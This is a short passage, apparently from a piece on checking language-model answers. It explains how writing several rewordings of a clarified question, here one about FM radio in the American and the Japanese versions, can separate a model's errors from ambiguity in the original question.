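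A user with only one model could also combine clarifications with rewording. For the FM question, they would write several equivalent versions of the American question and several of the Japanese one. Disagreement among the answers to the Japanese versions would point to errors by the model, while a difference between the American and Japanese answers would point to the ambiguity in the original question. Clarifying the question first should make it easier to reword without changing its meaning, because the rephraser can no longer choose the country.
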